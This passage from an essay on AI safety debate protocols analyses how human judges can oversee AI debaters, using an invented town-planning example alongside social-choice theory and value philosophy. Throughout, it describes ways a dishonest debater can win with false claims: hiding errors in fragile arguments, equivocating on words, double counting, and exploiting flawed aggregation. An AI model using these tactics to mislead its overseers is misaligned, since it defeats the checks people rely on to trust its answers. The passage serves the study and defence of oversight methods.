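If each answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. ρ is 2 for a claim that needs two true subclaims and 10 for one that needs ten. The parties could set the rewards for a ρ of 10 instead, so that Bob would no longer gain from his lie, but Alice's reward for an honest argument would drop from 0.25 to 0.01.

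Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d levels of splitting. The first, completeness, is that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are stable, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. The second, soundness, is that if Alice answers only a share s of the questions correctly, some Bob can keep her average reward to about s/ρ^(d+1). An Alice who is right half the time thus earns about half as much as one who is always right. Soundness doesn't require stable splits, and it holds even when Alice chooses subclaims that nobody can answer.

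These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

The original version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability with conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is to be true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which describe how likely each subclaim is to be true without regard to the others. A limit on the marginals still lets Bob arrange the errors so that they all occur together or never overlap, and a stable argument must hold under any such arrangement.

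Stability is harder to achieve when errors can occur together. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each study has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is almost certainly right. But if the studies share the same flawed data, many could be wrong at once. The corrected definition allows for this, so it guarantees only that the chance of a wrong majority is at most 40%.

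A post called *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises a similar concern about the 2025 version, which used majority votes over independent evidence to make arguments stable. The original researchers had already said that the protocol could not verify this independence. The post's author doesn't work on debate, and nobody who does had checked the analysis. But the general concern is reasonable, especially for policy, where five reports on a bus line may all rely on the same traffic survey.

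### Picking a subclaim at random

The three researchers who found and fixed the error have also developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al.). In this version, Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her verdict is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random and continues the debate there.

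He calculates how often to pick each one. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Bob gives every subclaim i a weight tᵢ, and solves this problem:

minimise t₁ + … + t_q, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

This is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are sums. The smallest possible total is the verdict's fractional block sensitivity. This sensitivity is at most ρ exactly when the split is ρ-stable, so both protocols work for the same arguments.

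Bob then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If Alice's verdict is false and the aggregator is correct, some of her answers must be wrong, and correcting them all would change the verdict. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block and have a combined weight of at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

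In Li and colleagues' example of a majority vote among published papers, suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. The majority can be on the other side only if at least 17 of those 66 don't support the claim. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 4. If Alice is lying about the majority, he has about a one in four chance of picking a paper that she has misrepresented.

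If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to change the verdict. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. Bob might have to check all 50 to find the mistake.

The difference grows quickly with the number of levels in the debate, because Bob has to pick out a wrong answer at each one. If the sensitivity is at most ρ throughout a debate with d levels, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least ρ^(−d). With three levels, that is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 125,000 when ρ is 50. At these rates, Bob would need about 300 debates to have a 99% chance of catching Alice when ρ is 4, and more than 570,000 when ρ is 50. Checking every leaf would mean looking at nearly a million questions (99³), so the protocol saves a great deal of work when ρ is 4 and not much when it is 50.

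The new protocol has some clear advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Training should therefore be easier and more stable. Bob also needs to understand only how the parts of the argument fit together, and can leave the judge to decide whether the last part is true.

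Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose a checker can see the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest Bob to help, but can learn what people would say about a leaf only by asking them. If the tree has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs about ρ^d questions to be reliable. With three levels and a ρ of 50, it would need at least 100,000 questions to be right 90% of the time. If it asked fewer, Alice could hide her mistakes where it was unlikely to look.

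This limit assumes that every leaf question is different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Real policy questions may be easier. If residents dislike one noisy plan, they will probably dislike a similar one. But using such patterns would require some knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues doubt that anybody could read human judgment the way one reads a program's code.

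### Checking without a second debater

Debate also needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think this may be unrealistic and look for ways to check a single system. The system claims to have carried out a long calculation that depends on many human judgments. The checker exchanges messages with it and asks people about only a few of those judgments.

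One of their methods works if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when any small share of the human answers changes. If that share can be as large as ε, the number of questions people must answer grows roughly as 1/ε. A false result would require many false answers, so a few spot checks will probably find one. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, although their protocol and this one are otherwise hard to compare. This method requires the whole calculation to be fixed at the start, while recursive debaters can split their claims as they go.

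Chen and colleagues suggest making a calculation more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. That helps with careless answers, but it would not make a sensitive verdict easy to check. Suppose a verdict depends on seven comparisons all being right, and five people answer each one. Three wrong answers out of 35 can reverse the verdict if they all concern the same comparison. That is a smaller share than one out of seven, so spot checks would be even less likely to find a wrong answer.

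Their other method doesn't need robustness. It works if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from sums and products with few factors. The formula for the town's total, with its terms for pairs and triples of measures, seems to fit, but the method has to check it at values other than 0 and 1. A computer can calculate the formula's value when c is 17, but a person can't judge how good it would be to close a street seventeen times. We therefore doubt that this method could check human judgments about policy, though it might help with databases, the use Chen and colleagues intend.

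They also cite a proof that no method that uses a single system can work for every calculation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check every answer.

### Claims that one package is best

We have found no one who applies these results to polycentric questions, so the application is our own. In the invented town, Alice claims that closing the street and starting the bus line is the best package. She splits this into seven subclaims, one for each rival package, and the claim is true if all seven are true. A mistake about any one of them would reverse the verdict, so the sensitivity is 7.

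A verdict on seven subclaims has a sensitivity of at most 7, because a weight of 1 on each subclaim always satisfies Bob's linear program. A plan with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,023 alternatives, and the claim that it is the best has a sensitivity of 1,023.

Alice can't avoid this by splitting more gradually. If she halved the rivals repeatedly, she would reach a single rival after ten levels. Each split would have a sensitivity of only 2, but over ten levels the sensitivities would multiply to 1,024.

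Debate can show that a package is not the best much more easily than it can show that a package is the best. To reject a package, Alice only has to name one better rival, so her verdict depends on a single comparison, however many rivals there are.

If Bob picks one subclaim at random, his chance of catching a false claim depends on how many rival packages are better than the one Alice names. If Alice says that the car park alone is the best package, three of her seven subclaims are false, so Bob's chance of picking a false one is three in seven. If she says that all three measures together are best, only one subclaim is false, and his chance is one in seven.

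The large number of rivals would not matter if the measures were separable. Alice could then defend a plan with ten measures by making one claim about each, plus the claim that the measures don't affect each other. The sensitivity would be 11 instead of 1,023. If the measures fell into independent clusters, Alice would only have to defend the best package within each cluster. Interactions make debate harder because they rule out these shorter arguments.

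The figure of 1,023 also applies only if Bob has to pick at random. If he can work out which rival is better, he names it and the judge makes one comparison. For ten measures, an AI system that predicts human judgments well could probably examine all the rivals. According to one comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, weak forms of obfuscation are common in "find me the best X" tasks, because Alice may know that more work would turn up something better. In most such cases Bob can win if he has more computing power than Alice. The comment proposes giving each side more computing power in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. This seems a sensible test for policy packages, though it won't help when the better plan is too hard for either side to find.

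Even when Bob can't find a better rival, the protocols can reject a true claim that is too sensitive to its subclaims. Suppose the parties agree to allow a sensitivity of at most 5. Alice's claim about the street and the bus line is true, but Bob can point out that its sensitivity is 7, and she loses. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can similarly defeat a true but unstable argument by casting a little doubt on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

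Rejecting a fragile argument therefore loses an answer rather than producing a false one, as long as everybody understands what the rejection means. A council could easily take Alice's defeat as a sign that the street closure was a bad idea, when Bob had shown only that her argument was too fragile to check.

The council might also do better to ask only whether the street closure and bus line would be better than leaving the town as it is, which requires just one comparison. A yes would not prove that the package was the best one, but it would be enough for many councils.

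### The conditions for a reliable verdict

The guarantee that Bob will catch a false claim at a useful rate depends on bounded sensitivity and two other conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by UK AISI's alignment team, likewise lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions.

Each leaf question must also have an answer that doesn't depend on the rest of the debate. In the proofs, the human judge is a function that takes a question and returns yes or no, so a question gets the same answer wherever it comes up. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to answer the last question without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she can't adapt her answer to the branch she is in. This safeguard is useful for a question like which version of a software library is running, but "is the bus line worth having?" has no single answer unless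 the question specifies whether the street is closed.

Finally, the aggregator must return the right verdict whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. The proof that Bob can catch Alice assumes that a false verdict implies at least one false subclaim. If the aggregator is wrong, the verdict can be false even when every subclaim is true, and Bob will find no error however many subclaims he checks.

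## Errors in how subclaims are combined

When the aggregator is wrong, Alice can answer every subclaim truthfully and still win with a false claim. Similarly, someone who checked every logic gate in a computer would not learn whether the program it is running is malicious.

In Barnes and Christiano's early physics debates, some dishonest debaters deliberately went first and approached the problem in the wrong way. The honest side then found it hard to rebut a series of true claims.

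Many automated fact-checkers face the same difficulty, because they split a claim into parts, check each part and combine the results. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on such systems, warns that if a claim is split badly, the verdict can be wrong even when every part is checked perfectly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a split preserves the truth.

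*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested fact-checkers on stories that put true statements in a misleading order. A method that checks facts one at a time scored 50.45% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A method that also checked the order of events scored 65.25%, which is still poor. Language models wrote all the stories, so the scores might differ for misleading texts written by people.

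### Interactions that nobody listed

The simplest error is to leave out an interaction. Alice might say that closing the town's main street is worth −4 and the bus line is worth −3, so doing both is worth −7. The first two figures are correct, but the measures are worth 6 together. Bob can't correct this in the sub-debate about the street. He could point out that a bus line would help, but the claim there is about closing the street alone, for which −4 is correct. The court in Fuller's underpass case had a similar problem, because the suit concerned only one crossing.

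Bob therefore needs to be able to dispute the aggregator itself, which Li and colleagues don't allow. A debater who proposes a split that the agreed aggregator rejects loses at once. Ruling out challenges to the aggregator is reasonable for a majority vote among published papers, where people can check the rule in advance. To check a rule for the town in advance, they would have to know how the measures interact, which is much of what the debate is about.

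Under Barnes and Christiano's rule against misleading combinations of true claims, Bob could dispute the aggregator during the debate. In the town example, Alice would have to add a subclaim that nothing else affects the total. Bob could refute this with one counterexample, by showing that the street closure and the bus line are worth 6 together.

The judge would then have to consider two measures at once, which is harder than considering one. The extra subclaim also makes the argument longer. In a debate with five levels, splitting each claim into four subclaims instead of three raises the number of leaf questions from 243 to 1,024. If Bob has to pick subclaims at random, he is less likely to find the false one.

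The claim that "nothing else matters" is literally false for almost any policy. Closing a street also affects delivery drivers and people who like to watch the traffic, so a dishonest Bob could win every debate by naming something Alice had left out. Alice would do better to claim that nothing else would change the verdict. Bob would then have to show that the missing effect was large enough to change it, and the judge would have to estimate the effect's size.

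Alice could also make each interaction a subclaim. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that does something similar. The model that splits a claim must write the logical formula that joins the parts and list any causal links. If the model can't produce a valid split, the system checks the claim as a whole.

These subclaims would be harder to judge. A person has to compare four packages to judge an interaction between two measures, and eight to judge one among three. With twenty measures, Alice would also have to choose which of the many possible interactions to list, and Bob would have to notice if she left out one that mattered.

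Neither remedy works if both debaters overlook the interaction. Barnes and Christiano told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and to accept any claim on which the two agreed. This saves a lot of time when the honest debater knows everything relevant. But if neither debater notices that the street closure and the bus line affect each other, they will agree that nothing else matters, and the judge will accept their claim. Two copies of the same model seem especially likely to overlook the same things.

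### Branches that contradict each other

Two sub-debates can also start from different baselines, meaning different assumptions about what else the town will do. Suppose the judge in the street sub-debate assumes the town will add the bus line. Closing the street would then raise the total from −3 to 6, so she approves the closure. The judge in the bus sub-debate assumes the street will stay open. Adding the bus line would then lower the total from 0 to −3, so he rejects it. Both judges are right given their assumptions, but the town ends up with a closed street and no buses, which is the worst package in the table.

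Bob could question the assumption in either sub-debate. But while he is confined to the street sub-debate, he can't show that another judge has rejected the bus line.

Alice can promise the same budget twice in much the same way. Suppose the town has £1 million to spend, and the bus line and the car park would cost £700,000 each. The town can afford either but not both, so a debater who sees only one bill has no reason to object.

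Double counting is harder to notice because the two claims don't conflict. Suppose closing the street would cost £3 million. The judge finds in one branch that residents value the extra quiet at £2 million, and in another that their homes would be worth £2 million more. Alice adds these up and says the £4 million benefit exceeds the cost. But the homes would be worth more only because buyers would pay for the quiet, so the real benefit is £2 million, which is less than the cost. A debater who could examine only the branch about house prices would find its estimate accurate.

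Bob could expose all three errors if the rules let him object that two branches contradict each other or count the same thing twice. The judge would have to read two branches instead of one, which is only a little more work. The debaters would have more to do. A recursive debate normally follows only one branch, so nobody has written down what the other branches assume, and the debaters would have to work through at least two before Bob could compare them. With twenty branches, there are 190 pairs that might conflict.

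Conflicts over money should be the easiest to catch, because a computer can add up the costs. *SoK* reports that a system using a logic solver to check financial claims accepted none of 600 false ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. But a solver would count quiet and higher house prices as two separate benefits unless somebody had specified that they were the same one.

Another possible remedy is to show one judge the assumptions behind every branch. With twenty branches of ten assumptions each, the judge could read all 200, but 19,900 pairs of them might conflict. A shared list would make this easier by giving each assumption, such as whether the bus line is running, a single entry that every branch must use. But the sub-debates would no longer be independent, because changing one entry would mean reopening every branch that relied on it.

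The list would also include only the assumptions that somebody had thought to write down. If every branch took for granted that the bus company would stay in business, the judge would see no conflict. The list would not reveal an interaction that everyone had missed either, because the branches could share all their assumptions and still leave it out.

### Words that change their meaning

Suppose Alice argues that closing the street won't hurt the shops, because the street will be accessible and accessible streets keep their customers. To defend the first point, she shows that people in wheelchairs will be able to move easily along the new paving. To defend the second, she cites towns where shoppers can easily reach the centre by car or bus. Each point is true in its own sense of "accessible", but together they don't support her conclusion, because a street that is easy to move along may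 still be hard to reach.

In either sub-debate, Bob can ask Alice what she means by "accessible", and she can choose the meaning that suits her in that one. If he can't refer to the other sub-debate, he can't show that she used the word differently there.

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem often, partly because debaters had to explain unfamiliar ideas in about 250 characters. In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air and sometimes didn't. They also give a simple example in which Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct if "between" includes 5, but Alice has counted 5 twice.

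The remedy was cross-examination, which in the human debates meant questioning a debater's teammate. With AI debaters, the rules require saving a copy of Alice when she makes a claim, and Bob can question this copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so its answer can't depend on which branch the debate took. If it says that 5 belongs only to the first range, Bob disputes the second count, and if it says only the second, he disputes the first. If it says that 5 belongs to both, he disputes the claim that the two counts add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

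Bob could use the same method to find conflicting baselines, though this application is our own. He could ask one copy of Alice whether her claim about the street assumes a bus line, and another whether her claim about the bus line assumes a closed street. He could then object that the two branches conflict without the debaters first having to work through both, which would otherwise be the main burden of raising the objection.

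In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class of problems. NEXP includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for Alice to write out. Because her copies can't coordinate their answers, she has to settle on a complete solution in advance, and Bob can question any part of it. This result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

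Cross-examination adds little to the judge's work, because it takes place outside the main debate and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. But it may make training harder. Barnes and Christiano worried that debaters would try to be unpredictable to their opponents while staying consistent with their own copies, and they suspected that this game had no stable solution. An honest debater's copies might also disagree about an obscure question irrelevant to the dispute. Cross-examination also still requires Bob to think of the right question.

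### When several people judge

All these errors can occur with a single judge. Developers might instead put each leaf question to several human judges and take the majority answer. That can produce a contradiction even if each judge's views are consistent.

Suppose three judges agree that the town should close the street if two conditions both hold, and otherwise should not.

| | Closing the street raises footfall | Buses can carry the displaced visitors | The town should close the street |
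|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges accept each condition, so an aggregator that requires both conditions would approve the closure, even though two of the judges oppose it. If the panel voted on every question, it would accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

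The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A majority of the judges may think the contract was valid, and a different majority may think he broke it, even though only one judge thinks both.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an even starker example of the disagreement. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the money. But two of the three accept each condition, so a vote on the conditions would approve giving up the pay rise, which none of them supports.

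Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox is that a court's result can depend on whether its judges vote on the premises or on the conclusion. List and Pettit were more concerned with what they called the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting on every question can give a group contradictory views. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two, and notes that later theory grew out of the discursive dilemma.

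List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. In their theorem, two or more judges answer at least two basic questions, such as whether footfall will rise and whether the buses can cope, and also say whether both things are true. The judges' answers are complete, which means that they accept each claim or its negation. They are consistent, so nobody accepts both. And they are deductively closed, so everybody accepts whatever follows from the claims they have accepted. No voting rule can guarantee that the group's answers will have these three properties and also meet all of the following conditions:

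1. Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views, as long as each judge's own answers have the three properties.
2. Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which judge holds which views.
3. Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The panel in the table shows why. Two judges accept that closing the street raises footfall, two accept that the buses can cope, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Each claim has the support of two judges, so anonymity and systematicity require the panel to treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true. That implies that closing the street raises footfall, which the panel has rejected.

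### Which condition a debate could give up

List and Pettit wrote about groups in general, so the application to debate is ours. Recursive debate already violates systematicity, because the judges vote only on the subclaims and the aggregator derives the conclusion without using the judges' views on it.

A debate could give up anonymity by letting one person judge everything or by appointing someone to resolve contradictions. The proofs about debate similarly treat human judgment as a single function. The verdict then depends on who the judge is, which matters much more for a transport policy than for a software library's version number.

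Giving up universal domain would mean relying on the judges' views to fit a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the dilemma disappears if the views are "unidimensionally aligned", meaning that the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority's answers then match those of the judge in the middle. The three judges in the table can't line up in this way, because each disagrees with both of the others on one question and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

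A debate might bring the judges' views closer to such a line, but it couldn't guarantee that they would fit it, and nobody could check whether they did if each judge answered only one question.

The panel could also give up completeness and decline to answer when it is too divided. List and Pettit report that with k questions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. For three questions that is more than two thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. For twenty questions it is more than 95%. They think a group that needed so much agreement would usually get nothing done. This might be acceptable in training, where a debate without a verdict could earn no reward, but a council still has to decide what to do about its street. Giving up consistency or deductive closure would be worse, because the group would have contradictory views, or views whose consequences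 contradict each other.

### Voting on the premises or the conclusion

The two ways of voting tend to lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and their errors are independent.

| | Voting on the premises is right | Voting on the conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 83% | 89% |
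| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

Judges are more likely to approve a closure if they vote on the premises than if they vote on the conclusion, whether the closure is good or bad. This is because, in a vote on the conclusion, a judge who doubts either condition votes against the closure, even if most of the other judges think that condition holds.

The errors of AI judges may be strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that adding AI models to a panel made little difference after the fifth, and that even large panels were equivalent to only about two or three independent votes. Correlated errors may make the discursive dilemma less common, because it arises only when judges disagree, but they make the judges' agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

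Voting on the premises lets a group give consistent reasons for its decision, which is important for a court. This method is harder to justify when the voters will bear the cost themselves, as the workers would. It also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the questions. The workers approve the sacrifice if a manager asks them about the three conditions, even though they would unanimously refuse it if he asked only about the sacrifice.

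List and Pettit point out that no claims are naturally premises. One person may accept both conditions and conclude that the town should close the street. Another may be sure that closing it would be a mistake and conclude that one of the conditions is false. In a recursive debate, Alice chooses which claims to treat as premises when she splits the main claim.

A vote on the conclusion can also reveal considerations that the premises leave out. Suppose a judge accepts that footfall would rise and that the buses could cope, but still thinks the street should stay open. She may have thought of something neither debater mentioned, such as access for ambulances. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover judges like her, whose answers don't fit the agreed rule, but their votes could show that the aggregator is wrong.

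Developers could therefore ask a few people to judge both the premises and the conclusion, and look into any case where someone's judgment of the conclusion doesn't match their judgments of the premises. Testing an aggregator this way would take little effort for the town's three measures. It would work less well for a plan with twenty measures, because few people could form a reliable view of the whole plan.

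## Value judgments that change with their context

Even a sound aggregator doesn't help if a leaf question can't be answered on its own. "How many buses fit on the high street?" has the same answer whatever else the town decides, but "Is a two-point loss to residents acceptable?" may not. If the council adopted all three measures, residents would lose 2 points, while shopkeepers and commuters would each gain 3. Most people would want to know what else those residents put up with before deciding whether the loss is acceptable.

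The theory of debate assumes that people can answer anyway. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about UK AISI's research, models the human judge as an oracle, which is computer scientists' term for something that answers any question in a given set:

H: X → ΔY

The judge H takes a question from the set X and returns a probability for each answer in the set Y, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The question is the only input, so the rest of the debate can't affect these probabilities unless the question mentions it.

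Suppose half the judges imagine residents who already live beside a waste depot and say the loss is unacceptable, while the other half imagine a quiet suburb and say the loss is acceptable. In the model, this disagreement looks the same as random error, which developers can reduce by asking more people. But a larger sample would only show more precisely which residents people tend to imagine.

### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

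In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic argument against adding up values. Being conscious of something can't have great value in itself, because people are conscious of many dull things and this is worth little. A beautiful object that nobody is conscious of also has little or no value. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object has great value. If all three premises are true, the whole is worth much more than the sum of its parts. Moore called such a whole an organic unity.

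Moore thought that two bad things can form a whole much worse than their sum, and that adding something bad might even make a whole better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives his example of punishment. He considered both vice and pain bad, but thought it better for a vicious person to suffer punishment than to escape it. Many people would reject that example, though they might accept others.

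Suppose the town's council once promised residents that it would keep lorries off their road at night, and broke the promise. An apology without compensation would seem insincere, and compensation without an apology might look like an attempt to buy the residents' silence. Together they would make amends. A judge might score the apology alone at 1 point, the payment alone at 1 and the two together at 5. The apology doesn't make the money buy more, so no forecast of the effects would reveal the extra 3 points.

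### The same loss with a different weight

Philosophers often try to measure how much a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these contrast arguments and objected to them, as Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains. The most famous comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by and lets him die. Rachels argued:

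1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets someone die.
2. The two men act equally badly.
3. If a difference doesn't matter in one pair of cases, it doesn't matter in any other pair.
4. So in euthanasia, too, killing is no worse than letting someone die.

Kagan disputes the third premise, which holds only if a factor adds the same amount of value wherever it occurs. If factors interact, killing may be worse than letting die in one pair of cases and no worse in another. Rachels could still be right about euthanasia, but he would need a different argument.

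Alice could make the same mistake about the town. She asks a judge to compare two quiet suburbs that are alike except that residents of one lose 2 points. The judge considers the loss minor, and Alice gives it the same weight in the town. But suppose the council squares each group's total loss, as in the earlier example of the waste depot and the delivery route. For residents with no other burdens, losing 2 points counts as 4. For residents who already bear a loss of 6, the same loss raises the squared total from 36 to 64, so it counts as 28. The judge was right about the suburbs, but the loss should count seven times as much in the town.

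The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. In his holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason for doing something in one situation can be no reason at all in another, or even a reason against it. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if you then learn that they stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it from them is no longer any reason to give it back to them, not even one outweighed by the library's claim.

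A critic could reply that the reason was always to return things to the people entitled to them, and that this reason never changes. Dancy's argument holds only if no list of such qualifications is complete. In the town, a loss to residents is normally a reason against a plan. But if residents lose only parking spaces that they fenced off on public land without permission, the loss may not count against the plan at all.

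Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, applies the same idea to value. He argues from a link between values and reasons that even a thing's intrinsic value can change with its context. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which inequality arises only because extra people exist. Parfit called this inequality a bad feature but wrote that it doesn't make the outcome worse. If he was right, a judge can't tell how much inequality matters from the size of the gap alone and also needs to know how the inequality came about.

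### Does the extra value belong to the parts or the whole?

Moore and Dancy disagree about whether a part's value can change inside a whole. Moore thought it stays the same, so in the example of the broken promise, the apology and the payment are still worth 1 each and their combination adds another 3. On the other reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended, the value can change, so the payment might be worth 4 when it comes with an apology. Both readings give a total of 5, and Hurka (1998) shows in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that they can always agree on the total.

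Moore's reading may still fit some views better. If deserved pain became good, the right response to punishment would be only to feel glad. His reading lets one approve of the punishment and still regret the pain. Similarly, the losses of the town's residents may be worth accepting for the sake of shopkeepers and commuters, but they still seem to be losses, so the council has some reason to compensate the residents.

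If Moore is right, the leaf question "how much is the payment worth?" has a fixed answer, and a recursive debate goes wrong when its aggregator only adds up the values of the parts. If those values change with context, the aggregator can add them up, but the leaf question has no fixed answer. *Two kinds of holism about values* distinguishes two assumptions: that the values of the parts add up, and that they don't change with context. Together they rule out organic unities of either kind, so the paper argues that one must be given up, and it keeps the second, as Moore does. A debate that asks an oracle value questions and adds up the answers relies on both assumptions.

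Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions the principle through a discussion of Schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore would treat the pleasure as good but the whole as bad, while a holist can deny that pleasure is good in such cases.

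Brown has a more technical reply, which is that values can add up after all if one divides the whole properly. In his framework, the parts of a claim are whatever follows from it. The simplest rule for adding them would be

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

But if X and Y are the same claim, this gives v(X) = 2v(X), so everything is worth zero. The rule goes wrong because it counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule is

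v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

Let X be "the street is closed" and Y be "there is a bus line". Then "not-X or Y" means that the town doesn't close the street without a bus line. If we leave the car park aside, only one set of values satisfies this rule and gives all four packages their correct totals. "The street is closed" is worth 2⅓, and "the town doesn't close the street without a bus line" is worth 3⅔, for a total of 6.

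The interaction no longer appears as a separate term, but these numbers would be useless to debaters. Nobody could arrive at 2⅓ by thinking about a closed street. We had to calculate it from the totals for all four packages, and the debate was supposed to find those totals.

Brown compares such incomplete claims to the property of being red. Anything red must be some particular shade, and if the street is closed, there must either be a bus line or not. He concludes that only the values of complete alternatives matter in practice. That may reassure philosophers worried about additivity, but a debate split by measure asks people to value the incomplete parts.

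### Writing the context into the question

An obvious remedy is to include the context in the leaf question. Alice could ask, "Is a two-point loss acceptable for residents who already live beside a waste depot, if shopkeepers and commuters would each gain three points?" Even Dancy could agree that this question may have an answer when the shorter one doesn't. Bob can object if Alice leaves out something important.

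The judge may then need more and more detail to answer the question. They might ask whether the residents agreed to live near the depot, whether anyone compensated them, and whether they are poorer than the commuters. A sensible judge would also ask whether the town could avoid the loss. Here it could, because every group would gain 2 points if the town left out the car park. So to decide whether one group's loss is acceptable, the judge has to consider the whole case, including the alternatives to the plan.

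Leaf questions won't always grow this much. Holism implies that almost any fact could change a value judgment, but most facts may still make no difference. If only three facts matter, the question stays short. Even if ten yes-or-no facts matter, the judge has to consider only the combination that describes the town, not all 1,024. Philosophers chose their examples to show that context can make a difference, so we can't infer from them how many facts usually matter.

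Debaters also need a way to say that a question is incomplete. If Alice must answer "yes" or "no" about an unspecified two-point loss, either answer may be misleading. It would be more honest to answer "It depends on what else the residents bear," and a debater who says this and names the missing facts should win. In the oracle model, allowing this only requires adding "incomplete" to the set of possible answers. Training would have to stop debaters from using that answer to avoid every hard question.

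### Options that nobody can rank

More context doesn't help when the values at stake have no ranking. Suppose the town can restore a medieval church or build a youth centre, and after hearing everything relevant, a judge finds neither better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slightly better restoration, with one more window repaired, would be better than the youth centre. The judge may not think it is, in which case the original options weren't equally good.

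Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Some conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues instead that they can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. On either view, an aggregator makes a mistake if it treats "neither is better" as "equally good". One sub-debate finds that neither the original restoration nor the youth centre is better, and another finds the same for the youth centre and the improved restoration. The aggregator would then conclude that the two restorations are equally good, even though one has an extra window.

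In the debate over packages, Alice wins if her proposal is at least as good as every rival. When some packages can't be ranked against each other, there may be no such proposal. The rule would then have to let her win if no rival is better than hers. An honest debater could win with either the church or the youth centre, as long as she claimed only that nothing was better. The council would still have to choose between them, and the debate would have given it no reason to prefer either.

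### Judges who disagree for good reasons

Judges can also disagree reasonably even when each knows all the facts and has a clear ranking. One judge thinks no plan should leave any group worse off, so he rejects the package of all three measures. Another accepts it because he thinks large gains for most people can justify a small loss for a few.

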